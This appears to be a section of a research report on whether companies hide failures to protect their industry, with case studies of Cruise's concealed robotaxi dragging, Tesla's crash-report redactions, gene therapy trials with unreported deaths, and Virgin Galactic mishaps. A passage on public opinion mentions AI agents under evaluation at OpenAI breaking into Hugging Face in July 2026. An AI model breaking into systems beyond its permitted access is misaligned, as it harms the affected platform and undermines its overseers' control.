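Related work looks at poor performance instead of misconduct. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment on whether seeing one algorithm do badly discourages people from using unrelated ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that it does, summarizing a "one bad apple" effect in which people became less willing to use other algorithms even for different tasks. This supports the general idea but does not repeat either of the earlier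 experiments.

For AI developers, the main question is whether customers and politicians who hear about one company's failure turn against its competitors. In the closest test, a further experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, then rated another of the same kind. The average rating was 5.14 for the other algorithm, 4.46 for the other person and 4.21 for the other brand. Participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's decisions. The spillover from an AI failure may therefore depend on whether the public blames the AI or blames the company's managers for letting it happen.

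### Public opinion after the 2026 break-ins

A real test of spillover came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Polls from the following months show that the public was worried about AI. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A slowdown is milder than the ban that the robot makers in the model fear, but it would still affect every company.

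These polls do not show that the break-ins caused the worry. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reported in June, before the break-ins, that a Pew Research Center survey had found an overwhelmingly negative view of AI. In August, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scepticism in a Pew poll had crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time. The timing fits a spillover from the July break-ins, but it also fits a decline in public opinion that had already begun. People also had other reasons to dislike AI, including fear for their jobs.

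The public also distrusts the companies as a group. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Euronews, 2026) reported that people trust AI's makers even less than they trust AI, and *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reported that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. We would expect these results if AI developers share a reputation, but a question about "AI companies" can't show whether people distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic or Google. A better poll would have asked about each company by name before and after July, and compared people who had heard of the break-in with people who hadn't.

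Share prices would be a faster measure, but a study like Barnett and King's would be harder to do for AI. They found that accidents affected large companies' share prices much less, probably in part because these companies have many other businesses. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so even serious damage to its AI business might be hard to see in five days of trading.

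### What a cover-up adds

None of these studies measures how much more rivals lose when a company is caught hiding a failure than when it reports one honestly. The four-company model's result depends on whether that increase is proportionally smaller for rivals than for the guilty company. The chemical and toy studies measured the effects of accidents and recalls but did not separate companies that had tried to hide a problem from those that had reported it promptly.

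The Volkswagen study does involve a cover-up, but the failure and the deception were almost the same thing. The study has no comparison case, so it cannot show how much the other German makers would have lost if Volkswagen had admitted that its diesel engines were too dirty. They might have lost considerably less. Buyers would probably still have moved away from diesel, but most of the other makers' loss came from damage to their reputation, and some of that damage was presumably a reaction to the cheating. Volkswagen must also have lost more by cheating than it would have by admitting the problem, and the study does not show whether cheating increased its loss or its rivals' loss by the larger factor.

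An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Two groups would read about the same dangerous act by one developer's AI. One group would read that the developer reported it the next day, and the other that a journalist uncovered it a year later. A third group would read about no failure. Everyone would then rate that developer and its competitors by name. Comparing the groups would show whether the cover-up multiplied the damage more for the developer or for its competitors.

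## What did self-driving car companies disclose about their crashes?

Data on share prices and sales can show why companies might want a rival's failure kept quiet, but not how managers decide what to tell people after an accident. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, has an unusually detailed public record of such decisions. After a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report.

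### The crash and the first night

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. According to Cruise's summary of an engineering analysis, the car had also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

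Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. Early news stories and a fire department statement blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent much of the night trying to correct this account, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise staff told reporters that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. This was false, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night that it was false. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two or three car lengths behind the robotaxi.

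At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues in an online channel that the car had driven on after the collision. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6:28 staff received a 45-second video that showed it.

### What Cruise told the press

Cruise's senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct the press statement. One participant recalled the argument that the company would lose credibility by editing a statement it had already agreed on. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee wrote in a message that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

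Cruise staff kept showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. They also kept saying well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, and several news outlets published the claim. Staff didn't remove the claim from their notes for reporters until 13 October, after a Cruise lawyer objected.

### What the regulators saw

Cruise answered to several regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its driverless permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects nationwide. Cruise planned to play each regulator the 45-second video and wait for questions.

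Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", and the team chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything. But nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meeting. Wood played the video over a home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it.

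Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. But the written report it filed that afternoon left out the dragging, even though the instructions asked for "post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it said he hadn't known about the dragging. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It disclosed that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward only in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to add this.

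The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV briefing said that Wood played the full video, again with interruptions. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. One Cruise participant agreed, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Nobody disputes that Cruise never told the DMV that its car had dragged someone. Two employees had heard secondhand that a colleague at the briefing was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed.

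That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two days later a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise about it. Cruise did not comment, and on 6 October Forbes published what seems to have been the first public account. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

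### Did Cruise mean to deceive its regulators?

The DMV concluded that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, and that this made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Quinn Emanuel agreed that Cruise should have pointed out the dragging, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed the faulty video transmission, poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government.

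Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and confirmed the dragging to city officials on the same day. A plan to hide it from the DMV alone would have been foolish, since government agencies share information. This is good evidence against a coordinated plan, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a few people realised the DMV had missed the dragging and decided not to point it out.

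The investigation also had gaps. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and some former employees it wanted to interview had been laid off. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...* (Mathews, 2024) quotes a remote operator on duty that night who said nobody from Cruise had ever asked them about the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though GM pressed for the correction to the third report. Cruise also blacked out many passages of the technical analysis, including the number of cameras on the car.

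Bryant Walker Smith thought the worst part was that Cruise misled the public, and that at some point it did so intentionally. The record supports the charge of intent, because senior leaders knew about the dragging, discussed whether to correct the statement and chose not to, while their staff kept repeating a false claim.

Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, argues that the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open than Cruise. If he is right, Cruise may have kept silent more because that is common in the software business than because of any special fear for self-driving cars.

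Cruise's written reports led to a criminal case. In November 2024 the company admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A bad internet connection could explain what regulators failed to see in a meeting, but not what Cruise left out of a written report.

### What the silence cost

Cruise stopped all its driverless operations within days of the suspension and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his co-founder resigned. Nine more people, including senior leaders, left in December because of the company's response to the crash, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. Cruise had almost 4,000 employees before the cuts, according to Mathews.

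Cruise's fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in the criminal case. Its settlement with the injured woman was much larger, between $8 million and $12 million according to Mathews.

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after putting more than $10 billion into the company. It would be wrong to attribute all of that loss to the cover-up. GM said that the business would need too much more time and money and that competition was growing, and both might have been true even if Cruise had disclosed everything about the crash from the start.

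Even if Cruise had disclosed promptly, it would still have faced the woman's claim, a recall and an investigation. It might also have lost its permits, because the car's behaviour was one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension. But by early November Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car still. A suspension for the software fault alone could plausibly have ended within months, whereas Cruise had still not resumed driverless rides when GM gave up on them more than a year later.

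The four-company model suggests that Cruise should have disclosed the dragging to the press at once, because it was almost certain to come out. Over 100 employees knew, and by the end of the first day a federal agency and several city officials had seen or received the video, so the secret lasted less than four days. Cruise's leaders seem to have been thinking about the next day's headlines, an extreme case of managers giving too little weight to later losses. They may also have felt they weren't hiding anything, since they believed they had shown the regulators the video.

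### What happened to Waymo

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, was Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco. Officials had sometimes criticised the two together. Mathews says that in the summer of 2023 the head of the city's transport agency attacked companies like Cruise and Waymo on a podcast, partly with inaccurate claims about the data they shared. Waymo therefore had some reason to fear sharing the blame for Cruise's crash.

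The DMV suspended only Cruise, however. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California let it extend its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Bay Area. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Much of that growth would probably have happened anyway, but Waymo no longer had to compete with Cruise for passengers in San Francisco.

Waymo also set itself apart by publishing more. In December 2023 it compared its injury crashes over seven million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and the next year it put its safety data on a public website. Publishing a good record makes sense for a company that expects outsiders to distinguish it from a competitor with a bad one. Waymo may still have been harmed if riders or cities became warier of robotaxis in general, but nobody has measured how many did.

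### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its incomplete report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. When NHTSA introduced the order, the agency's acting head said collecting the data would also help build public confidence, according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*.

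The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems can steer and control speed, but a human must pay attention throughout. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a crash if the system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the crash's end.

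| Type of system | Report within five days of learning of the crash | Report by the 15th of the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | Less serious crashes, mainly those with over $1,000 of property damage |
| Level 2 driver assistance | The same, except for towing | None |

Companies must report a crash even if they have not verified the facts. Breaking the rules can cost them up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The current rules took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes them. They give companies more time to report serious crashes than Cruise had in 2023, when the first report was due within a day.

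The order applies only to crashes, so most near misses fall outside it. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything would not have to be reported. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was drafting safety requirements that month for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such rules would affect all the companies, including careful ones.

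The public can download the reports, which in mid-2026 covered crashes reported up to 15 May. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that they are a poor basis for comparing companies' safety. Companies don't have to say how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may look worse than one that learns of crashes only when customers complain.

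### Tesla's redactions

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential as business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The narrative is the most important of the three, and it is where Cruise should have reported the dragging.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold its written accounts of all its crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. It released all 17 accounts in May 2026. Electrek judged that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found a few worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a person was driving the car remotely in at least two of them.

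The theory of unravelling predicts that a company with a mostly blameless record will publish it. Tesla instead withheld its crash narratives, calling them confidential business information, and put up with months of suspicion. The narratives might have shown competitors how much Tesla relied on remote drivers, but Tesla may have worried more about the public learning this.

The dispute continues. In March, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep information about eight reported crashes confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA's head that Tesla's safety data had serious statistical problems. In November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on. Parts of the federal records were still blacked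 out.

### Was there a shared motive?

People at Cruise mentioned harm to the whole field after the dragging was public, when they were arguing against penalties for the company. For a call with NHTSA on 13 October, staff prepared the argument that a formal investigation would be "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". On the morning of the suspension, Vogt asked the DMV's director, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" The messages from 2 and 3 October, when the company decided what to say, are about headlines on Cruise itself.

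There is also no sign that competitors knew of the dragging and kept quiet. Cruise contacted trade representatives after the crash, but Quinn Emanuel found that this early outreach mostly repeated the press statement and blamed the Nissan's driver, so the representatives would have learned no more from it than the public did.

The evidence of joint efforts to weaken reporting is slightly stronger. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the 2023 amendment responded to industry concerns. The 2025 version cut more paperwork, for example by ending duplicate reports and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. Any company would welcome those changes, even one with nothing to hide. Because the public reports name the company, even opposition to the whole order could come from each company's fear for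 its own reputation.

Tesla's redactions are further evidence that robotaxi companies did not share a motive to protect the industry by obscuring their crashes. The other companies could also have claimed confidentiality for all of their crash narratives, but none did, which made Tesla's redactions more conspicuous.

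## Why did gene therapy researchers leave deaths and illnesses unreported?

Gene therapy treats disease by giving patients genetic material, which a disabled virus usually carries into their cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His death led to the discovery that researchers across the field had failed to report hundreds of deaths and illnesses to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Their reasons are harder to establish than Cruise's, partly because a death in a clinical trial can look like the result of the patient's existing illness.

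### The warnings before Gelsinger's death

Gelsinger had a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, but he controlled it with a strict diet and nearly 50 pills a day. According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), the trial tested the safety of a possible treatment for babies with the disorder and did not aim to improve his own health. He was the 18th person to receive the virus. It set off a violent immune reaction, his organs failed, and doctors declared him brain dead four days after the injection.

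The university's team did not hide what happened to Gelsinger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, heard about his reaction before he died and alerted researchers running similar trials, according to the BioWorld reporter Lisa Seachrist. But two earlier participants had suffered serious side effects. The rules required the team to tell the FDA immediately and pause the trial, and it did neither. The team also didn't tell Gelsinger about those side effects, or about two monkeys that had died after high doses of similar viruses. He might have withdrawn if he had known.

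In January 2000 the FDA suspended all human research at the university's gene therapy institute, which later closed its programme. The university settled with Gelsinger's family for an undisclosed sum and paid the government $514,000. James Wilson, the institute's director, agreed in 2005 to five years of restrictions on his research with patients.

### The 691 cases

In October 1999 the NIH asked about 70 researchers who were delivering genes in the same or a similar way for their safety data. Many late reports followed. According to *Distillations*, 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these cases, fewer than 6 percent. The other 652 match the number of reports that Representative Henry Waxman asked the NIH to hand over in January 2000, according to his office's *Gene Therapy*.

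The NIH wanted to know about every serious adverse event, meaning a death, life-threatening illness or comparable harm to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it, so the figure does not mean that gene therapy harmed 691 people. *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), an NIH working group's review of the agency's oversight, notes that most trials were small and enrolled people with severe diseases, many of whom would have died or fallen ill anyway. The group presumed that Gelsinger's death was the first in ten years that gene therapy had directly caused.

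The missing reports still mattered, because a small trial can rarely show whether a treatment is killing people. Suppose 20 people with advanced cancer join a trial, and half of them would die within a year without the treatment. If 12 die, the two extra deaths could easily be chance. If the same thing happens in ten such trials, there are 120 deaths instead of the expected 100, which is much harder to explain by chance, but nobody will notice unless all ten trials report to the same place.

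### Two agencies with different rules

Researchers answered to two agencies with different requirements. The FDA's rules covered every gene therapy trial, while the NIH's covered trials it funded and trials at institutions that received NIH money for genetic research.

| | FDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported | The trial's sponsor, often a company | The lead researcher |
| What they had to report quickly | Serious and unexpected events associated with the treatment | All serious adverse events |
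| Deadline | 7 days for a death or life-threatening event, 15 days for others | Immediately |
| Who could see the report | The FDA, with few exceptions | The public, once the NIH had removed patients' details |
| Power to stop a trial | Yes | No |

The NIH and the FDA had different reporting rules, so a researcher could easily follow one agency's rules and break the other's. If a man with advanced cancer died because his tumour had spread, the NIH required the researcher to report the death immediately. The FDA let the sponsor wait until its annual report, because the death was expected and the treatment hadn't caused it.

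Seachrist reports that Jay Siegel, a senior FDA official, told a meeting in March 2000 that his agency had received all the necessary reports in time. The Pennsylvania trial was clearly an exception. If Siegel was right about most of the others, researchers had generally reported to the FDA, which kept their reports confidential, but failed to report to the NIH, which could publish them. They may have wanted to avoid publicity, but they may also have been confused about the rules, because the FDA asked for less than the NIH did.

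They also had less to fear from the NIH. In 1997, its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which discussed gene therapy trials in public, had lost its power to approve them. Many people told the working group that this had made the committee's recommendations seem unimportant.

### Secrecy, money and fear for the field

Some researchers and companies sent reports to the NIH but marked them confidential, which confusion cannot explain. The advisory committee could not review these reports because it met in public. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) reported that researchers had not told the NIH about the deaths of at least six patients, and that one investigator who did report a death had asked officials and committee members to keep it confidential. An official notice quoted in *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies* suggests that researchers and companies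 had only recently begun marking reports confidential. The committee had already objected to the practice in early September 1999, about two weeks before Gelsinger died.

A company might have had a legitimate commercial reason for secrecy, since a detailed report could reveal the design of its virus to competitors. But the committee wanted reports with the trade secrets left out, so a company that marked a whole report confidential was hiding more than it needed to.

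Financial interests may also have discouraged researchers from reporting harm. Wilson had a stake in the company that owned the technology his trial was testing, though he denied that this affected the study. The NIH working group noted a widespread perception that such conflicts of interest influenced gene therapy trials in particular. The group did not compare how often researchers with and without a financial stake reported harm, so it is hard to say whether these conflicts explain many of the missing reports.

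Researchers also had good reason to fear for the whole field. Jennifer Doudna, who later helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told Distillations that Gelsinger's death made most of the field disappear for ten years or more, and that scientists didn't want the words "gene therapy" in their grant applications. BioCentury reported that the newspaper stories of November 1999 had badly shaken the research community.

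But alarm at being exposed is not evidence of why people had kept quiet. No researcher seems to have said at the time that they left a death unreported to protect gene therapy. The NIH working group treated the field's reputation as a reason for disclosure, arguing that only an open system could restore public confidence.

### The reforms and their opponents

In November 1999 the NIH proposed to define serious adverse events, set a deadline for written reports and ban labeling reports confidential. The following March, a group chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Macklin asked the advisory committee to go further. The group wanted researchers to immediately report every serious event that the treatment might have caused, even an expected one, and an independent monitor to decide whether a link was possible.

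Some of the committee's members resisted. M. Louise Markert, a paediatrician at Duke University, said very sick patients had countless adverse events and that the consent form already listed the expected ones. Estuardo Aguilar-Cordova, who ran gene therapy laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine, said the FDA had the staff and expertise to make sense of so much data, but the committee had neither. These are reasonable objections that don't depend on a wish to protect the field's image.

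The NIH working group was also divided when it reported in July 2000. Some members wanted reports of deaths and illnesses to go only to the FDA. Others wanted the NIH to publish them almost immediately, without patients' names. Most wanted the NIH to keep receiving the reports and experts to interpret them before any public discussion. All members agreed that nobody should enter a trial until the advisory committee had finished reviewing it. According to Distillations, the two agencies then tightened their monitoring, inspected more trials and set up a new system for reporting serious side effects.

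It is less clear how much the scandal reduced funding and research. Stanford Law School's *A fatal reaction* includes a passage from the journal Science which says, as Doudna does, that Gelsinger's death held the field back for nearly a decade. These are broad judgements rather than counts of trials or grants. Research did not stop immediately, as the FDA still had 206 active applications to test gene therapies in May 2000, eight months after the death. Years of grand promises had also produced very little that worked, which gave investors another reason to lose interest. Wilson eventually helped to revive the field by developing adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), a gentler family of viruses for delivering genes.

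### Leukaemia in the French trial

Researchers in Paris handled a serious failure more openly. They had taken stem cells from the bone marrow of ten children born without a working immune system, used a virus to insert a healthy gene, and put the cells back. The treatment worked, but in 2002 one child developed leukaemia. The researchers stopped treating new patients, made the case public and soon published evidence that the virus had inserted the healthy gene next to a gene that can cause cancer. Four of the ten children eventually developed leukaemia, and one died.

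This openness set back other researchers. After a second child fell ill, the FDA suspended 27 American trials in January 2003 because they used similar viruses. Their researchers lost time through no fault of their own, but they learned about a danger to their patients. In the four-company model, that lesson would offset part of the spillover. Haseltine argues in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that the safeguards that followed Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases are the direct reason patients can now get approved gene therapies.

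The French team could be candid more easily than most because it had already given children working immune systems, so the public could weigh the harm against an obvious benefit. But a sponsor with no such success has also disclosed a death quickly. Terry Horgan, the only volunteer in an American gene-editing trial, died in October 2022. *A 27-year-old with a rare disease has died* (Ungar, 2022) reported his death by early November, citing the non-profit his brother had founded to try to save him.

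### Sarepta's third death

In 2019 the NIH stopped collecting reports of harm from gene therapy trials and left the job to the FDA. After that, a company could meet its American reporting duties without informing a body set up for public discussion.

Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company, told the FDA about a death in 2025 but was slower to tell the public. Two teenagers had already died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, its gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and Sarepta had announced both deaths. In June, a 51-year-old man died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus. On 16 July, the company announced job cuts and a stronger safety warning for Elevidys but did not mention his death. Journalists revealed it within two days.

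Sarepta's chief executive said the death had not been material to that announcement. Investors evidently thought it was, because the shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company first refused, then agreed to a pause. Some of this would have happened even if Sarepta had announced the death itself, since a third case of liver failure was bad news for Elevidys. Concern for its own sales and share price is enough to explain Sarepta's silence.

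### Two children's deaths in China

In March 2025 a six-year-old girl, whom journalists call Mei, became the first person to receive a gene-editing therapy aimed at the brain. Gene editing alters a patient's existing DNA instead of adding a new gene. Mei had a rare mutation that slowed her development but did not threaten her life. Her parents paid $860,000 towards a treatment developed by Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist in Shanghai. She died of a severe immune reaction seven days after doctors at Xinhua Hospital infused trillions of viruses into her spinal fluid.

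The hospital's ethics board concluded that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment (McCarthy, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*). In September a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600. Neither the hospital nor the researchers told the public. In February 2026 Zilong Qiu's team published its animal research in Nature without mentioning Mei, and the journal says it had not known about a human trial. Her parents asked the university to investigate and retract the paper. It refused, and they went to journalists. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) revealed the death in July, sixteen months after it happened.

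The second child was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who died in August 2025 after a high dose of a therapy from the Shanghai company HuidaGene. The company disclosed his death a year later, after a months-long investigation by STAT News, according to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026). HuidaGene said it had told the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies on time and had submitted its analysis to a journal in January. The findings, including the death, appeared in *Cell* in October. This suggests HuidaGene did not plan to hide the death forever. But other researchers went without the warning for a year, which was a long time because high doses of AAVs had already killed boys with Duchenne in other trials.

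Both were investigator-initiated trials, which doctors at major Chinese hospitals could run after a local review, without approval from the national drug regulator. McCarthy cites an analysis that found such trials of cell and gene therapies had enrolled more than 30,000 people since 2015, twice as many as trials overseen by the national regulator. Caixin Global's *Patient deaths in China trials spur US demand for FDA scrutiny* (2026) explains that researchers had to report deaths to ethics committees and regulators, but not to the public.

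China had changed these rules before either death became public. A regulation that took effect in May 2026 limits such trials to top-tier hospitals and requires them to publish more information. Hospitals must also register each study with the National Health Commission and suspend it after a serious adverse event, according to the law firm Han Kun (2025). Caixin Global reported in August that most advanced hospital-led trials had stopped and that none of the 93 studies registered by then involved gene editing. The new rules probably explain more of that slowdown than the scandal does, because they came first.

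In November a Shanghai task force reported that the researchers had failed to flag warning signs in monkeys and had left Mei's death out of the Nature paper, though it found no fabricated data. The ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence, and the consent form had not highlighted the risk of death. The authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026).

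The damage could also spread to Chinese researchers who had no part in either trial. In August two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency had inspected the trial site within the previous year. They cited the deaths of the two children and of a man treated with an experimental cell therapy from the company RiboX. The FDA carried out only 46 trial-site inspections in China between 2012 and early 2023, while the country now registers more than 5,000 trials a year, according to PharmaVoice. The proposal would therefore exclude almost all Chinese data unless the FDA inspected far more sites.

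The lawmakers complained about the secrecy as well as the deaths, which suggests that concealment added to the losses of other Chinese researchers. When the French team disclosed its leukaemia cases, the FDA paused trials that used similar viruses but didn't reject French medical research. But rivalry between the United States and China makes this weak evidence, and the House of Representatives had backed a ban on Chinese trial data in June, before the deaths came to light.

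### Did researchers protect the field together?

None of the Chinese researchers or companies has said publicly that they kept quiet to protect gene editing. Jane Qiu (2026) quotes no one giving that motive in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, though several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm. The founder of a rare-disease organisation also said she knew of other trials with unreported deaths. These accounts are evidence that separate groups each kept quiet. The founder would speak only anonymously because she feared political repercussions from the state.

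There is little evidence that competitors knew about particular deaths and kept them secret. *Three deaths in China shake trust* (Cross, 2026) reports that Kiran Musunuru, an American gene-editing scientist, knew early on about both children's trials and expected them to end badly, but that doesn't show he knew a child had died. In 1999 the FDA did tell other researchers about Gelsinger's death, but newspapers were covering it within weeks.

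The confidential labels and the resistance to stricter reporting in 2000 come closest to a joint effort to hide failures. Several researchers and companies used the labels, but they could have copied one another or followed similar legal advice without any agreement. The committee members who opposed the stricter rules complained mainly about the workload. The proposed reports would have named the researchers but not the patients, so even a researcher who cared only about their own trial would have had a reason to object.

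## How much do commercial spaceflight companies reveal about mishaps?

Spaceflight companies can rarely hide a failed launch, because an exploding rocket is hard to miss, whereas people can mistake a death in a clinical trial for the result of the patient's illness. Companies have more choice about how fully to explain a failure and whether to mention damage that only their own staff have seen. Virgin Galactic, which sells short trips to the edge of space, has had publicly visible failures as well as one that almost nobody could see.

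### Three failures at Virgin Galactic

On 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's rocket plane, SpaceShipTwo, broke apart during a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. Scaled Composites, which had built the craft, was operating it. Wreckage fell across five miles of desert, so the companies could not have hidden the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated and completed its public report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), within nine months.

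The co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early. According to SpaceNews, the NTSB blamed Scaled Composites for failing to guard against a single human error, and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial launches, for rushing its review of the test permit. Scaled Composites and Virgin Galactic helped gather the facts but did not write the conclusions.

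In February 2019 another SpaceShipTwo flew to space and landed safely, but with serious damage to its tail. Before the flight, technicians had covered air vents in the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the back, and the trapped air forced open a wide gap. "I don't know how we didn't lose the vehicle and kill three people," later said Todd Ericson, the company's vice president of safety, who left after the incident.

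The public learned of the damage two years later from Nicholas Schmidle's book *Test Gods*. According to The Space Review, Virgin Galactic had not discussed it publicly before that part of the book came out. The company had listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2019, eight months after the flight, which gave it a strong private incentive to avoid the subject.

The third failure happened on 11 July 2021, when Virgin Galactic flew its founder, Richard Branson, to space in front of the world's press. Schmidle (2021), in *The New Yorker Reports*, writes that a yellow warning light came on nearly a minute into the rocket's climb because the craft was flying at too shallow an angle. A red light followed, according to *Pilots saw 'red light' warning during Virgin Galactic's historic spaceflight*. The craft landed safely but left its assigned airspace on the way down, and the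 FAA later found that Virgin Galactic had not reported this as required.

The FAA opened an inquiry on 11 August, a month after the flight, but the public heard nothing about the deviation until Schmidle's article appeared on 1 September. The next day the FAA announced that Virgin Galactic could not fly again until the investigation was over (Associated Press, 2021). The timing suggests that publicity hastened the announcement, though the FAA might have made it anyway, because the company was preparing to fly three Italian researchers within weeks.

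Virgin Galactic called the article misleading and said that the pilots had responded correctly when high winds changed the craft's path. It also said that the craft "did not fly outside of the lateral confines of the protected airspace", according to Futurism's *Off Course*. That statement could be true even if the FAA was right, because protected airspace has a floor as well as sides. The FAA let the company fly again on 29 September, after the company agreed to reserve more airspace and change how it communicated with the FAA during flights.

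The public learned the most about the crash, which nobody could have hidden, and the least about the tail damage, which may have been the most serious near miss. Three events at one company can't establish a general rule, especially since outside investigators look into a death but not a damaged tail. But they show how much the public's knowledge of a company's safety can depend on whether a failure is visible.

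### The learning period

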